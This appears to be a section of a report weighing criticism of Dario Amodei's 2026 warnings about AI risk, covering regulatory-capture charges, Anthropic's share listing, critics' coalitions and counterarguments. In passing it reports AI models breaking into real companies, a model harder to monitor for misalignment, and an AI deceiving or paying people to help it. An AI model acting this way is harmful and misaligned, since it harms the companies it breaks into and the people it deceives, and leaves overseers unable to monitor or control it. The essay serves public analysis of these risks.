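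## How commentators and researchers judged the warnings

Outside government, people argued about Amodei almost as much as about AI. Some thought he was promoting his company, some thought he asked for far too little, and some thought he was frightening people without good reason. Others agreed the danger was real but didn't want the head of an AI company to manage it.

### The charge of self-interest

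When an executive warns that his product could overpower humanity, he is also telling investors that it is extremely powerful. Quartz called the January essay a "positioning statement" and pointed out that Anthropic had updated Claude on the day the essay appeared. The timing means little, since AI companies update their products constantly. But the essay did present Anthropic as a responsible company in a dangerous business, which is a useful reputation.

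David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which a company uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes how the argument flared up in August after the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker had heard this second-hand, and Anthropic called it "complete and utter nonsense".

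Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half its revenue on them. Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $65 billion a year, would spend less than a tenth of one percent. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a set level.

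Exemptions protect small companies, but not a company that is about to catch up with Anthropic. They also may not help developers of open models, who can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya responded to the September essay by accusing Amodei of making a case to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. The French company Mistral, which publishes its models, raised a similar concern in July, when it objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

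Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice between regulation and competition. Big restaurant chains can follow food safety rules more easily than family businesses can, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison supports having some rules, but it is weaker evidence that competition in AI would survive them, because only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier AI and losing even one would matter.

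In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf argues that Amodei asks governments to require what Anthropic already does, so the rules would burden his rivals more than him. This fairly describes the disclosure laws and embedded evaluators Amodei favoured up to September. It fits his November proposals less well, because a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days is far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. An equal delay for all companies would still tend to preserve their current ranking, which benefits the leader. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

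Other critics accuse Anthropic of weakening regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) complains that the company would not back a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators had removed key provisions. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with regulation would have had little reason to seek a weaker bill. The two accusations could both be true if Anthropic wants rules just strict enough to hamper its rivals but not itself, but critics would have to show this for each provision.

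### What Anthropic gained and gave up

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest stock market listing on record. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, and by 28 November the company was worth closer to $1 trillion.

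Amodei had already been warning people for more than three years, so the listing can't explain why he began. It might explain the timing of the September essay, but investors pay for growth, and a call to slow down seems unlikely to attract them. Karpf thinks the listing reveals Amodei's priorities. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it didn't make him delay going public, and that the company was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

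Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is poor evidence of either sincerity or hype, because US law can make a company liable for leaving serious risks out of a prospectus.

The company's safety measures are a better test, because they cost it something:

| Measure | What Anthropic gave up | What it could gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricting Mythos Preview in April 2026 | About two months of general sales of a model in its best class, and up to $100 million in free usage | Publicity, and close ties with about 50 partners |
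| Classifiers for biological weapons | Close to 5 percent of the cost of operating some models, and the goodwill of some biologists | A smaller chance that someone uses Claude to kill people |
| Embedded evaluators | At least $1 billion over five years for evaluation, and some secrecy | The trust of customers and regulators |
| The measures of 30 November | Six weeks' delay to the next model, and a 14-day wait before using new models for capability research | Time to repair its security |

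These costs are small. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in August. The company announced the six-week delay eleven days after selling the shares, so the delay could not affect the sale price.

The gains don't fit the marketing theory neatly either. Anthropic's revenue had grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025, partly because of demand for its coding tools, which programmers presumably buy because they work. The warnings also didn't lead Washington to treat the company gently. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) traces the six months from Amodei's 19,000-word January essay to the White House's shutdown of his company's best models. Anthropic has suffered enough harm to make pure hype an unlikely explanation for the warnings, but not enough to show that it puts safety before growth.

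### Where motive matters

Critics who establish that Amodei has a commercial motive have a reason to check his claims, but the motive alone doesn't show that the claims are false. Whether an AI model can help someone make a virus, for example, depends on the model, not on what Amodei hopes to gain by saying so.

A developer's motive matters more when outsiders cannot see its evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could seriously help a bioterrorist, and the developer then announces that it could, without publishing its tests. If the developer would make this announcement nine times out of ten when it was true and three times out of ten when it was false, the reader should raise the estimate to about 43 percent. If the developer profits from alarm and would make the announcement nine times out of ten whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay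 at 20 percent.

By this standard, claims that outsiders could not check deserve less weight, including Anthropic's 2023 findings on biological weapons and its estimate of Claude's share of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign. The account of the attack on Hugging Face needs much less discounting because METR examined the agents' records.

Companies deserve more trust when they admit something embarrassing. Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into real companies and that its pre-release checks had failed to detect how badly Mythos 5 might behave. A little suspicion is still reasonable, because a company that makes such an admission also advertises how capable its model is. Independent evaluators with the right to publish would reduce this problem, because readers would not have to guess at the company's motives.

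### Coxon, Hubinger and Olson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he complained that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after his post spread on X.

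Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Coxon's own estimate was 10 percent, according to Veiga. Olson reports that Amodei then said in television interviews that he agreed with Coxon's views.

Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger embarrassed his employer two months before it sold its shares, so both men probably meant what they said. Their sincerity makes it harder to dismiss the warnings as a publicity campaign, but it is weak evidence for the 10 percent estimate, because neither man showed how he had arrived at it. Coxon's post also made the danger sound more immediate than his estimate implies. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be between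 4 and 5 percent.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This doesn't answer Coxon, who thought the whole industry was reckless, because a company can have stronger safeguards than its competitors and still be reckless.

Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, argues that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would stop Anthropic's most advanced research, especially on AI that can build its own successors. She cites as precedents the biologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments, and countries such as the United Arab Emirates that have given up enriching uranium. She also thinks Anthropic could remain extremely valuable by helping businesses use the models it already has.

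Her precedents show that people can give up dangerous work, but the conditions were easier. The biologists were not running rival companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the Emirates could buy reactor fuel from abroad. Her commercial argument is weaker. She cites OpenAI's 80 percent price cut on a smaller model in July as a sign that customers want cheap AI, but the cut also suggests that a company selling only such models would have trouble making money.

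Amodei's best reply is that if one company stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. But this argument would justify almost anything a leading company might do, as long as a worse one was behind it. Olson's criticism is therefore strongest when applied to Amodei's decision to keep racing without saying what would make him stop.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good. The center also organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed.

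They make an unusual coalition:

- Safety campaigners, including Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- Supporters of open models, including Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face.
- Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.
- Prominent academics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and three winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics.
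- Writers and their representatives, including the novelist Joanne Harris and the head of the Authors Guild.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything." He thought they all saw the danger of a company that believes its own dominance is good for the world. The signatories are so varied that one shared interest is unlikely to explain the statement. They also can't have signed for the same reasons, since Soares wants AI development to stop and Verdon wants it to speed up. The number of signatories therefore doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

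The center made three specific charges, which are easier to check. One was that Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage. In support, the Future of Life Institute cites the company's stock market filing, in which Anthropic reported that Claude writes more than 90 percent of its own code. Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. Amodei had written in September that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", so the charge is largely justified.

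The center is also right that Anthropic in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, considered those commitments the core of the company's safety effort. The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, is more debatable. The company sought changes to the 2024 California bill but supported a later one, SB 53. The center has its own grievance here, because its political arm co-sponsored the 2024 bill.

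These charges show that Anthropic has behaved inconsistently, but not that it is more dangerous than its rivals. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That view makes sense if self-improving AI is the main danger and Anthropic is closest to building it, because even a careful company might fail.

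Anthropic told Nolan that it still wanted to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Whether this approach makes the world safer depends on how soon others would have built the same AI without Anthropic. If Anthropic has caused dangerous AI to arrive a year earlier, its care has to make up for a year of lost preparation. Amodei has conceded that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but neither he nor his critics have measured the size of that effect.

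### Huang and the case against alarm

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the most prominent person to call the warnings exaggerated. He said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, and suspected people who spread such fears of having "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He accepts that safety concerns are legitimate but regards them as an engineering problem. He wants companies to focus on testing and verification, and to develop AI as fast as they can without compromising safety.

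Huang is right that nobody has shown scientifically that AI will destroy humanity, but he gave no evidence that the chance is zero, and nobody else has shown that either. Most of the warnings also concern a longer period or a smaller disaster. Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, and the botnet Amodei warned about would cause financial damage.

In Ruberry (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, Huang argues that if AI companies insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". This would be a good answer to a company that admitted it had already lost control. But Amodei claims that companies could lose control of later models if they move too fast, which is a reason to slow down before that happens.

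Huang also said that the companies were really asking for relief from existing laws. Amodei's November outline doesn't support this, because it would leave companies liable for carelessness and let states add stricter rules in most areas. But Huang's suspicion had some basis, because according to the Future of Life Institute, experts criticised a draft Anthropic bill, leaked in October, for weakening the states' efforts.

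A slowdown in AI might reduce Nvidia's sales of chips to AI companies, so Huang has at least as strong a motive to play down the danger as Amodei has to play it up. At the White House lunch on 29 September, Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his warnings. Amodei answered that it was important to be honest, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord they agreed to that day, has also largely dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

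### Present harms and slow change

Other sceptics think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic's first safety policy focused too much on possible future disasters and too little on everyday dangers such as chatbot errors. She has called the company's safety image a "veneer". Clément Delangue, who criticised fear-based narratives at the Security Council, worries more that a few companies will control AI.

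Some remedies would help with both kinds of danger. A law requiring companies to report incidents would cover fraud as well as runaway agents, and an outside evaluator could examine either. But a safety team has limited time, and a company that sets its own priorities may choose to focus on distant harms that don't hurt its current sales. Khlaaf's criticism is a good reason to let outsiders help set those priorities.

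The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed academic case against alarm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology where mistakes could do serious harm. People would have decades to learn how to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient to measures that restrict AI to a few organisations.

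Their argument works well for hospitals and courts, which won't hand over important decisions just because a better model comes out, but less well for the AI companies, which adopt new models at once. The July agents caused trouble before OpenAI had released all the models involved, so slow adoption elsewhere gave no protection.

### How AI could physically kill people

The day after Amodei's UN speech, the Chinese commentator Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, asked whether Amodei was truly afraid or putting on a performance. In *“AI可能毁灭人类”喊到安理会上*, Hu (2026) can think of only one way AI could kill everyone, a virus that people could not resist, and he doubts that it would work. He writes that every virus so far has weakened as it spread, that people would fight back, and that an AI has no hands, so it would need human accomplices. He adds that AI might also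 wipe out the banks' records, but that the resulting chaos would not kill everyone.

Hu is mistaken about viruses, since smallpox remained deadly for many centuries until vaccination eradicated it. His point about hands is better, though Amodei's reply that an AI could get people to help by paying or deceiving them is plausible. Hu's strongest point is that a terrible disaster is different from extinction. A virus that killed a hundred million people would leave more than 98 percent of humanity alive. But Amodei's biological warnings mostly concern casualties in the millions, so they don't depend on extinction being possible.

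Hu concludes that people should take Amodei more seriously anyway, because the possible harms are so unequal. If he is wrong, the world will have spent some extra time on safety checks and made less quick money, but if he is right and people ignore him, they may not survive. This is a good argument for a short delay but a weaker one for a long delay, because AI may cure diseases and people would die while they waited. Deciding how long a delay is worthwhile requires some idea of how likely the disaster is.

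Hu also noticed that people closer to AI research seem to take the danger more seriously. They may know something others don't, but people who expect AI to be very powerful are also more likely to choose a career in it, and those who are frightened of it are more likely to choose Anthropic. A broader survey is therefore more useful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey took place in 2023, so it doesn't reflect the progress or incidents of 2026. In September, Veiga found no consensus among experts.

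### Whether company heads should manage the danger

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but still thinks the public should stop trusting him with so much power. In his view, money distorts good intentions in predictable ways, and Anthropic can revise any of its promises when they become inconvenient. The company's retreat from its pledge to pause supports this view.

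Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the people beside them, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron.

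Legal authority would not remove this temptation, since bank supervisors also earn less than many bankers and sometimes go to work for them. So far METR has not behaved as Karpf feared. Weeks after its staff began working inside Anthropic, it published evidence that the company was developing AI almost twice as fast as before. The Future of Life Institute promptly used that evidence against Anthropic.

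Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, and in September he wanted governments to make evaluators compulsory. Karpf is more persuasive about who should write the rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Officials could do this without waiting for a proposal from Anthropic.

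### What Altman and Musk promised

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours. Berkowitz reports that he promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI as well. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, though Anthropic later did. OpenAI paused training its most capable models that month, but by 15 September it had also released a new one, GPT-6 Astra. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported concerns that this model was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

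Elon Musk, who heads a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment of his own in the same post. Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, so he had a reason to be friendly, though a slowdown might reduce what it buys from him. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and launched his AI company that year. His endorsement is therefore a poor sign that his company will slow down.

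Employees' support is in some ways more informative, because they don't speak for their companies. Of the 1,134 people who had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. A plan designed only to help Anthropic would probably not have attracted so many people from its main competitor.

### Public opinion

Baker blames Amodei for turning Americans against AI, and thinks this is making it harder to build datacentres. Amodei replied that warnings were not the main source of the public's distrust. He thought AI companies had not yet kept their promises to benefit the world, and called this "by far the most accurate criticism" of them.

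Surveys by the Pew Research Center support Amodei's view of what caused public concern about AI. The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the first survey and spread widely before the second, when few Americans had heard of Amodei. In 2025, after he had predicted huge losses of office jobs, the share was 50 percent. The surveys measured general unease, which includes worries about jobs and privacy, so they don't show how many people fear a catastrophe.

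They also came before Coxon's resignation and the calls to slow down. The Center for AI Safety judged in its *AI Safety Newsletter* that the US midterm elections of November 2026 had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. The center campaigns for such regulation, and people choose candidates for many reasons, so the results are only a rough sign that voters want more control over AI than Washington has been willing to impose.
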